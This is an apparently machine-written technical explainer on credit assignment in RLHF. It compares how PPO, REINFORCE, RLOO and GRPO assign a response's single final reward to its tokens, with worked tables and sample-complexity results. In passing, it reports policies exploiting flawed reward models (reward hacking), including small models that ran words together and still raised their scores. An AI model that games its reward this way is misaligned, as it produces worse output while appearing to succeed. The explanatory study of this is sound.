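# Sparse and dense rewards in RLHF: assigning credit within a response

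## How a standard RLHF run scores a response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it after pretraining to shape the tone, format and helpfulness of a model's answers. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but in RLHF the whole response usually receives a single number as its reward. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and they call a reward dense when it arrives at many points within the response. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a response contributed to its reward.

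Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic recipe in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then collect human preferences between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. During this stage, the language model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far.

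### One prompt through the loop

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early test of RLHF, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced that work with small public models. One of its prompts is a post by a 22-year-old who has developed feelings for a friend while in a five-year relationship. The policy samples a summary token by token until it produces an end-of-text token. The reward model then takes the post and the finished summary and returns a score.

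The fine-tuned model's summary of this post scored −3.42. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary scored 2.87. The reference summary, written by a person, scored −1.66. The training program uses such scores to make the tokens of high-scoring summaries more probable and those of low-scoring summaries less probable, then repeats the process with new prompts. Huang and colleagues did this for a million summaries, 512 at a time.

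The scores come from a model of preference known as Bradley-Terry. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the response that the human judge chose, $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

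Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

If two responses have the same score, the judge should be equally likely to prefer either one. If the first scores 2 points higher, the judge should prefer it about 88% of the time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so developers can choose where to put zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* set it so that the reference summaries had an average score of zero.

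The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that turns its internal state into a single number. That layer can produce a number at every token, but the loss above uses only the one at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues print all the numbers for one summary. The outputs start at −4.87, fall to −7.04 at the word "for", climb to 0.24 at the closing question mark and reach 0.65 at the end-of-text token, which is the summary's score. The −7.04 doesn't show that "for" was a bad choice, because no comparison ever trained the output at that position. In every example the researchers looked at, the numbers before the end were almost always negative, whatever the summary. Because only the end-of-text output is a score, a summary that reaches the length limit without that token has no defined score, and the training program gives it −1.

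### The reward at each token

Reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward after every action. If each token counts as an action, the reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 at all the others, so the right-hand part, called the terminal reward, is zero until the last token, where the reward model's whole score lands. The left-hand part is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets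 its strength, and 0.05 is a typical value. Summing $r_t$ over the response gives its total reward,

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. When a policy drifts too far, the score can rise while the text gets worse. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained drifted very far from their starting point and earned higher total rewards than the other runs. They had learned to run words together without spaces, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

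The KL penalty is a dense reward because it applies at every token, but it carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score, which doesn't appear in its formula. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ is about 0.035, whether that token made the summary accurate or introduced a mistake. At the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero at every token. After that, on average, it always pushes the policy back towards the reference model, so a policy that followed the penalty alone would end where it began. The policy therefore has to learn everything about human preferences from the reward model's score at the last token.

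### Each token as an action, or the whole response as one

There are two ways to describe text generation as a decision problem. In the token-level view, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is simply added to the text. In the response-level view, generation is a bandit problem, in which the whole response is a single action with one immediate reward.

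In practice, RLHF mixes the two approaches. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes its set-up as a bandit environment, but the set-up applies a KL penalty at each token and uses a network trained to estimate the value of unfinished responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues object to this mixture in *Back to Basics* (2024). They argue that no real reward exists for any token before the last, so treating the full response as a single action is more fitting and more efficient.

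The token-level view supplies the vocabulary for both. The *return* from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but RLHF almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. The score applies to the response as a whole, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give early tokens less weight than late ones, as discounting would.

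The *value* $V(s_t)$ of an unfinished response is the return to expect if the current policy completes it. The *advantage* of a token is how much better that choice is than the policy's average choice at the same point. Because adding a token to the text involves no chance, the advantage takes a simple form:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If we ignore the KL penalty, the advantage of a token before the last is the change in the expected final score when the policy commits to that token. Knowing this number for each token would solve the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that training on the true advantage gives almost the least noisy updates possible, but that in practice an algorithm has to estimate it.

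A *baseline* is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the token being scored. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the baseline's contributions to the update cancel out when averaged over those tokens, weighted by probability.

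### What multiplies each token's gradient

All the algorithms below estimate the same gradient, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable. The multiplier $\Psi_t$, which is the part that matters for credit assignment, determines whether the update follows that direction or reverses it, and how strongly.

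**REINFORCE**, the oldest of these algorithms, uses the total reward minus a baseline. In the whole-response form that Ahmadian and colleagues use,

$$\Psi_t = R(x,y) - b$$

where $b$ can be the running average of all rewards so far in training. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this one number multiplies the gradient of every token alike. There is also a token-level form with $\Psi_t = G_t - b(s_t)$. It spares a token the KL penalties of the tokens before it, but the reward model's score still enters every multiplier in full.

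**REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)** samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each:

$$\Psi_{i,t} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Leaving response $i$ out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response. The multiplier is again the same for every token in a response. RLOO also subtracts the sum of the KL penalties from $R_i$, so a single token with a large penalty lowers the multiplier for the whole response.

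**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** comes from the 2024 paper DeepSeekMath. It compares each of $G$ responses with the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward depends only on the finished response, every token gets the same $A_i$, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. The original algorithm adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term instead of including it in $r_i$. Much recent work on reasoning drops this term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, trains on mathematics without a KL term and uses a rule-based checker instead of a reward model.

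Suppose the reward model scores four summaries of one post 4, 2, 1 and 1, and ignore the KL penalty. All the tokens in a summary share one multiplier, shown below for each method. REINFORCE uses a running average of 1.5 as its baseline, and GRPO uses the sample standard deviation.

| Score | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −0.71 |
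| 1 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −0.71 |

GRPO also changes how the multiplier reaches the gradient. It takes several update steps on one batch of responses, during which the policy moves away from the version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that sampled them. To correct for this, it weights each token by a probability ratio and limits, or clips, the effect of that ratio:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

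On the first step the ratio is 1, so the full multiplier for a token is $A_i$ divided by the response's length $|y_i|$, apart from the $1/G$ that all responses share. On later steps the multiplier is also scaled by the ratio. It drops to zero once the token's probability has risen by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$, typically 0.2, if the advantage is positive, or fallen by more than that fraction if the advantage is negative.

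**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** was the standard choice in early RLHF, and GRPO took its clipping from PPO. PPO maximises the same clipped expression as GRPO, but with a separate advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for each token. Clipping makes little difference to the multipliers in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average.

The per-token estimates come from a critic, a second network of about the policy's size that learns to predict the value $V(s_t)$ at every token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, turns those predictions into advantages. It starts from the error in each one-step prediction,

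$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step:

$$\Psi_t = \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is $\delta_t$ alone, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the sum simplifies to $G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus the critic's prediction. This estimate is noisier, but it is right on average even with a bad critic.

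Lambert illustrates the critic with a response whose predicted value climbs from 0.45 to 0.73 and whose final reward is 0.73. Treating those predictions as the values just before each of six tokens, and leaving out the KL penalty, GAE gives these multipliers:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Multiplier, λ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
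| Multiplier, λ = 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Multiplier, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

The reward model supplied one number here, as it did for RLOO and GRPO. The differences in credit between tokens come entirely from the critic, which had to learn its predictions from final scores of the same kind. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the credit for early tokens depends heavily on the critic. In a summary of 53 tokens, the longest that Huang and colleagues allowed, any difference between the final score and the critic's prediction at the last token counts toward the first token's credit with a weight of about 7%. In a response of a thousand tokens, that difference hardly affects the first token, so the opening words get useful credit only if the critic has learned to predict the final score from early in the response.

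## What one final score tells the model about each token

Suppose an answer has four sentences, and its expected final score is 0.5 before it starts. The expected score rises to 0.6 after the first sentence, drops to 0.2 after the second, recovers to 0.3 after the third and stays there after the fourth. The answer is then complete, so 0.3 is also its final score. The true contribution of each sentence is its advantage, which is the change it caused in the expected score.

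| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value afterwards | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True contribution | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Whole-response multiplier | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A whole-response update with a baseline of 0.5 multiplies every sentence's gradient by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which lowers the probability of all four sentences, including the two that helped. Only the second sentence did harm, and it gets half the penalty it should. An answer that scored 0.3 because it lost 0.05 in each sentence, or because it went wrong only in the last, would have received the same −0.2 for every sentence.

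### The final score as a sum of changes

The same bookkeeping works for tokens. Ignore the KL penalty, write $R$ for the final score, and let $V(s_{T+1}) = R$, since a finished response leaves nothing to predict. Then

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) build a learning algorithm on a closely related identity, which holds whenever an action fully determines the next state, as adding a token to a text does.

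With $V(s_1)$ as the baseline, the multiplier for the whole response is the sum of its tokens' advantages. For any one token, its own advantage is the signal and the other $T-1$ are noise. By definition, each advantage averages zero given everything before it, so advantages at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of the final score. If all $T$ tokens matter equally, each accounts for $1/T$ of that variance.

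Suppose a response consists of 100 choices between a word that adds 0.1 to the score and a word that subtracts 0.1, at even odds. Final scores then have a standard deviation of 1. To judge one choice from final scores alone, a researcher would compare the average score of responses that used the good word with the average of those that used the bad one. The true gap is 0.2, but with 50 responses on each side, the other 99 choices give the measured gap a standard error of about 0.2. It takes 400 responses in total for the gap to reach two standard errors. With 1,000 choices per response, it takes 1,000 responses for the gap to reach one standard error and 4,000 to reach two. In general, with $T$ choices per response, the noise grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so detecting one token's effect takes on the order of $T$ responses, whereas a score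 for the word itself would show the effect immediately.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance is at most 0.25. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage is therefore at most about 0.016. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition problems.

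Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, make a similar argument about the gradient itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average squared size of each token's gradient stays below a fixed limit, the variance of a whole-response gradient is at most proportional to $T$. For a batch of $B$ responses, they approximate the expected cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) as

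$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient, and $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, which is 1 for an unbiased method. For such a method, a batch of size $\nu$ gives a similarity of 0.71, and a batch a hundredth of that size gives 0.10. The upper bound on $\nu$ grows in proportion to response length, so longer responses may need larger batches, although $\nu$ itself may grow more slowly. The bound also assumes that the true gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer.

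The researchers also trained small networks to swing up a simulated pendulum, with the whole reward given at the end. In episodes of 5 steps, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation beat PPO at every batch size of 4 or more. At 25 steps, it needed 256 to 1,024 episodes per update to beat PPO. At 200 steps, it needed 65,536 to beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, and at that size it only tied with the other two versions.

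### When tokens don't share equally

The estimate of $T$ responses is too pessimistic for text with a few decisive tokens. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 each account for a tenth of the variance, around ten responses are enough to start seeing the effect of each one. The other 990 tokens still receive multipliers that depend entirely on those ten. This does little harm for many of them, because when the policy is almost certain of a token, the token's gradient is close to zero and a wrong multiplier has little effect. Length is therefore a poor guide to noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports that responses of the same length differ widely in total gradient size, and that training collapsed early with baselines that used length as a proxy for it.

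Correlated choices can make the estimate too optimistic. If a policy almost always apologises before giving a vague answer, only the rare responses that apologise and then answer precisely, or answer vaguely without apologising, help to separate the two effects. The effect of one choice can also depend on another. If a reward model rewards consistent spelling, neither "colour" nor "color" is better on average, and the first such word in a response has an advantage of zero. The second has a large advantage, positive if it matches the first and negative if it doesn't, so averaging scores by word would show no difference between the two spellings.

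Correlation between tokens' gradients also affects the size of updates, because gradients that tend to point the same way add up. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when this happens, longer responses have a systematically larger influence on training.

### Why averaging still sorts good tokens from bad

Whole-response updates are noisy but correct on average. Answers that begin with the example's first sentence score 0.6 on average, so over many such answers the average multiplier on that sentence is +0.1, which is its true contribution.

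For later sentences, the average multiplier has to be compared with the average across everything the policy might have written at that point. Answers that share the first two sentences score 0.2 on average, which gives the second sentence an average multiplier of −0.3. The average across all possible second sentences is +0.1, so this one is correctly rated 0.4 worse than average. The third sentence helped, yet its average multiplier is −0.2. That is still 0.1 better than the average at that point, which is −0.3. Because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, a sentence whose probability is pushed down less than average becomes more likely.

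The part of the multiplier that all the options share drops out of the average gradient for the same reason that a baseline does; *ResT* (2025) gives the proof. The remaining gradient is the one that the true advantages would have given. A training run almost never samples the same long opening a hundred times, but it doesn't need to, because a habit such as checking the units of an answer appears in responses to thousands of different prompts, and all of those responses adjust the same parameters.

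Averaging works here because the policy picks each token at random given only the text so far, which makes every choice a small randomised experiment. Old logs may lack this property. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines an agent's action and the recorded reward is always 1. The log is equally consistent with the action raising or lowering the expected reward by a half, so no amount of logged data can determine even the sign of the credit.

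When a run takes several update steps on one batch of responses, the gradient estimate needs a correction to stay unbiased. The exact correction weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If every token has become just 0.1% more probable, that ratio is about 22,000 for a response of 10,000 tokens, and a few responses can dominate the batch. The per-token ratios in PPO and GRPO avoid this, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that they give an unbiased gradient only for a substitute objective. Any guarantee of improvement is then relative to the older policy that generated the responses, so an update can make the current policy worse.

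### Lateness, scarce information and bad value estimates

A terminal reward has three separate problems, which people often group together as "sparsity". Fixing one may not help with the others.

The score's late arrival is a problem only for some training methods. Whole-response REINFORCE and RLOO use only the total reward, so they would compute the same multipliers if the reward model's score arrived at the first token instead of the last. A late score hurts methods that pass credit backwards through a critic's predictions, such as PPO with $\lambda$ below 1. Giving the score earlier can help those methods, but it adds no information about which words people liked.

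The amount of information in a reward limits what the model can learn from a response, no matter when the reward arrives. A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit, whether the response has 500 tokens or 30,000. If the policy already gets 90% of answers right, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. When every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Scoring more responses, or judging parts of each response, gives the model more to learn from.

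A bad value estimate misplaces blame. Suppose a critic in the four-sentence example predicts 0.5 after the second sentence, where the true value is 0.2, and is right everywhere else. With $\lambda = 0$, the harmful second sentence gets −0.1 and the helpful third sentence gets −0.2. Wei and colleagues point out that larger batches reduce noise but don't correct this kind of error. A perfect critic would recover +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 and 0 from the same final score, because it would already have combined information from many earlier responses.

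### How much more data outcome rewards need

In outcome supervision, the training data contain only a total reward for each response, while in process supervision every step has its own reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions outcome supervision is not far harder than process supervision, contrary to a widespread intuition.

They start from a fixed set of $n$ recorded responses with $T$ steps each. The learner fits a reward for every step so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its predicted total reward is then, up to a constant, at most

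$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The important term is the coverage coefficient $C$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ makes a choice to how often the policy that produced the data made it. The bound depends only polynomially on the length $T$, so outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision up to polynomial factors.

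This is surprising because errors could cancel. A fitted model might overrate the first half of every response, underrate the second half by the same amount and still match every total. The proof rules out damaging cancellation by using states that many paths pass through. If the model's errors differ across first halves that lead to the same state, no second half from that state can cancel them all, so some of the predicted totals will be wrong.

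Text generation as usually described has no such crossings, because the state is the whole text so far and only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They note that when tokens are the actions, $C$ becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole responses. If the new policy gives each of 500 tokens 1.1 times its old probability, that ratio is about $5 \times 10^{20}$. The theorem is still true, but with $C$ this large it guarantees nothing useful. It is informative when the policy stays close to the one that produced the data, or when many different wordings count as the same state.

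The paper also covers pairwise preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, but its guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of the scores grows. It also shows that learners who can sample rollouts can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best, because the advantages along a response add up to its final score minus a constant, as derived above. Using values as step rewards can change which policy is best. For example, a response whose value runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 has a higher sum than one that runs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, although its final value is much lower.

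*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) determines the polynomial factor. A learner with one label per response needs on the order of $T^4/\epsilon^2$ responses to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. With a reward at each step, the known lower bound is $T^3/\epsilon^2$. The paper's hardest case has two actions per step, no randomness in the environment and good coverage, so the extra factor of $T$ comes only from combining $T$ rewards into one number. This factor matches the rough count from the signal-to-noise argument.

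The same paper gives a much worse bound for tasks where a response earns 1 only if every step succeeds. A learner may then need on the order of $2^T$ responses, because almost every label in the data is zero. For 30 steps, the bound is more than 268 million responses. This is consistent with the result from Jia and colleagues, whose total is a sum of step rewards. An all-or-nothing score can be rewritten as a sum if the state records whether every step so far has been right. But a guessing policy almost never reaches the later states in which every step has been right, so $C$ becomes exponentially large.

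Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count how many times a learner must query the reward before it finds correct responses. They study a simplified language model with $k$ options per token and one correct response per prompt. If the base model already produces that response with probability $\alpha$, the number of queries grows with $1/\alpha$ rather than directly with length. If the base model does no better than guessing, outcome rewards can require about $k^T$ queries for a response of $T$ tokens, while a reward that checks each token as it appears needs about $Tk$. For 20 tokens with 10 options each, that is about $10^{20}$ queries compared with 200. They describe the barrier as computational because a learner may be able to fit a good reward model from modest data, as Jia and colleagues prove, but still have to search exponentially many responses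 to find one that the reward model scores highly. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) finds the same obstacle in a tree of reasoning steps, where every estimated value stays at zero until some response reaches the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues find that online learning from outcome rewards takes only about $T$ times as many attempts as learning from per-step rewards when a single dataset could cover everything the policies might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts required with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on, so long responses aren't the only source of difficulty.

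In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), Emadi asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell a good step from a bad one. He groups texts by meaning and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, leaving at most a fraction $\eta$ of it. The signal from step $t$ therefore fades as $\eta^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the final step. In a worked case with $\eta = 0.9$, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to 110 before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is 32. Extra rollouts from the same starting point add limited information. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

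This result matters less in practice than it seems to. If good and bad versions of an early step lead to almost the same success rate, the step's advantage under the current policy is close to zero, and failing to credit it does little harm. It matters more when the current policy fails to use good early steps that a better policy could build on.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo's doctoral thesis, reports a smaller gap for training a verifier to recognise correct chains of reasoning. Step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $T/\ln T$ for chains of $T$ steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps, provided that models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. Guo notes that this is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows for a polynomial gap.

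These theorems are compatible because they assume different things about the reward and the data, and some of them measure different costs.

| Work | What it counts | Main condition | Cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Recorded responses | Score is a sum; good coverage | At most polynomial in $T$ |
| Ren and Xie | Recorded responses | Score is a sum; good coverage | An extra factor of $T$ |
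| Ren and Xie | Recorded responses | Every step must succeed | About $2^T$ responses |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Reward queries | Base model only guesses | About $k^T$, against $Tk$ |
| Emadi | Outcomes needed to judge step $t$ | Later steps blur earlier ones | At least about $(1/\eta)^{T-t}$ |
| Guo | Examples for training a verifier | Different reasoning, same answers | A factor of about $T/\ln T$ |

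Whether a training run can learn from one final score depends on how often the starting policy already does well. One final score works well in ordinary preference training because the reward model gives graded scores, the starting policy's responses vary in quality, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. If the starting policy never solves a mathematics problem, every response to it scores zero, and averaging over more responses doesn't help.

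## Starting with whole-response rewards

The simplest option is to keep the final score as the only reward and give every token in a response the same multiplier. This also saves memory. PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. RLOO and GRPO don't use a critic, but they sample several responses to each prompt. Dropping the critic frees close to half of a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training.

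### Taking PPO apart

PPO was the standard RLHF method when Ahmadian and colleagues removed its parts one by one to see which were necessary. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). In each of the three settings, every method that used a reward model used the same one.

To test the critic, they varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on it. A lower $\lambda$ means more reliance. With Llama on HH, the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

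They then had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with reference responses from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
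| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The token-level policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, so each token's multiplier is its return minus a learned baseline. Comparing it with REINFORCE is the cleanest test of whether token-level estimates help. REINFORCE scored 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher, but with 1,000 test prompts, each gap has a standard error of about 2 points. The two methods therefore performed about equally well, and dropping the learned baseline did no measurable harm.

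RLOO's lead is larger, but it has a different source. Its baseline adjusts for how hard each prompt is, and it trains on more responses per step.

### Why one score was enough, and for what

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the starting model. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, but they started from random or weak models. A fine-tuned language model already writes competent answers, and at each point most of its probability falls on a few tokens. Wrong multipliers do little harm to tokens that are already nearly certain. In Ahmadian and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, at positions after the first, the most probable token held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens held over 90%.

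They also argue that the whole response can count as a single action, because once a token is chosen, the resulting text is fully determined. This is a valid way to state the problem, but it's a weaker reason to expect low noise. The policy still samples every token at random, and the noise from that sampling grows with length. Their responses were too short for this to matter much. With Llama on HH, responses averaged about 60 tokens for RLOO and 47 for REINFORCE.

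Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because no method they compared received a real reward for quality before the last token. PPO's critic learned only from final scores, and its estimates made training worse. None of the runs tested having a person or another model mark the bad sentences in a response, which would supply new information. The researchers list intermediate rewards as unexplored.

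The PPO runs may also have been poor examples of PPO. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. With Llama on HH, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39 for the token-level policy gradient. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and a reply of a dozen words will often lose that comparison. The researchers didn't check GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Those judgments can't explain the whole result, though, because PPO also got lower scores from the reward model.

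DeepSeek later found that the setting of $\lambda$ explained much of PPO's deficit on mathematics problems. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$. GRPO still had the advantage of needing no critic and no tuning of $\lambda$.

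### Training long reasoning on final answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek extended whole-response rewards to answers thousands of tokens long. It trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on examples. Rules gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

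At each training step, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The limit per response was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither behavior was directly rewarded.

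The run worked despite the noise calculated in the previous section. It used about 5.3 million responses, and the starting model was already right some of the time. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. According to DeepSeek's supplement, the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Lambert also notes evidence that this kind of training became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

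DeepSeek also explains that a critic's task is harder here than in chat, because a model that reflects may later reverse what it wrote, so its early text is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. PPO's per-token KL penalties also add up over the response, which may discourage the long answers that the task needs. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead of the reward.

R1-Zero's success depended on both a capable starting model and a reward that was hard to fool. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the policy could exploit them in a large run. It did use them to train the full R1 model on general helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. A policy can exploit a flawed reward even when the reward is a single score at the end of the response.

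### The usual choice in 2026

Methods without a critic are now the norm in openly documented reasoning work, and GRPO is the usual starting point. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, calls it the de facto choice for reasoning-oriented training, and *What Broke & Why* bases nearly all of its runs on it. Of the six policy-gradient methods that Lambert compares in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, only PPO needs a critic. There is less evidence about the strongest commercial models because their developers don't publish full training recipes.

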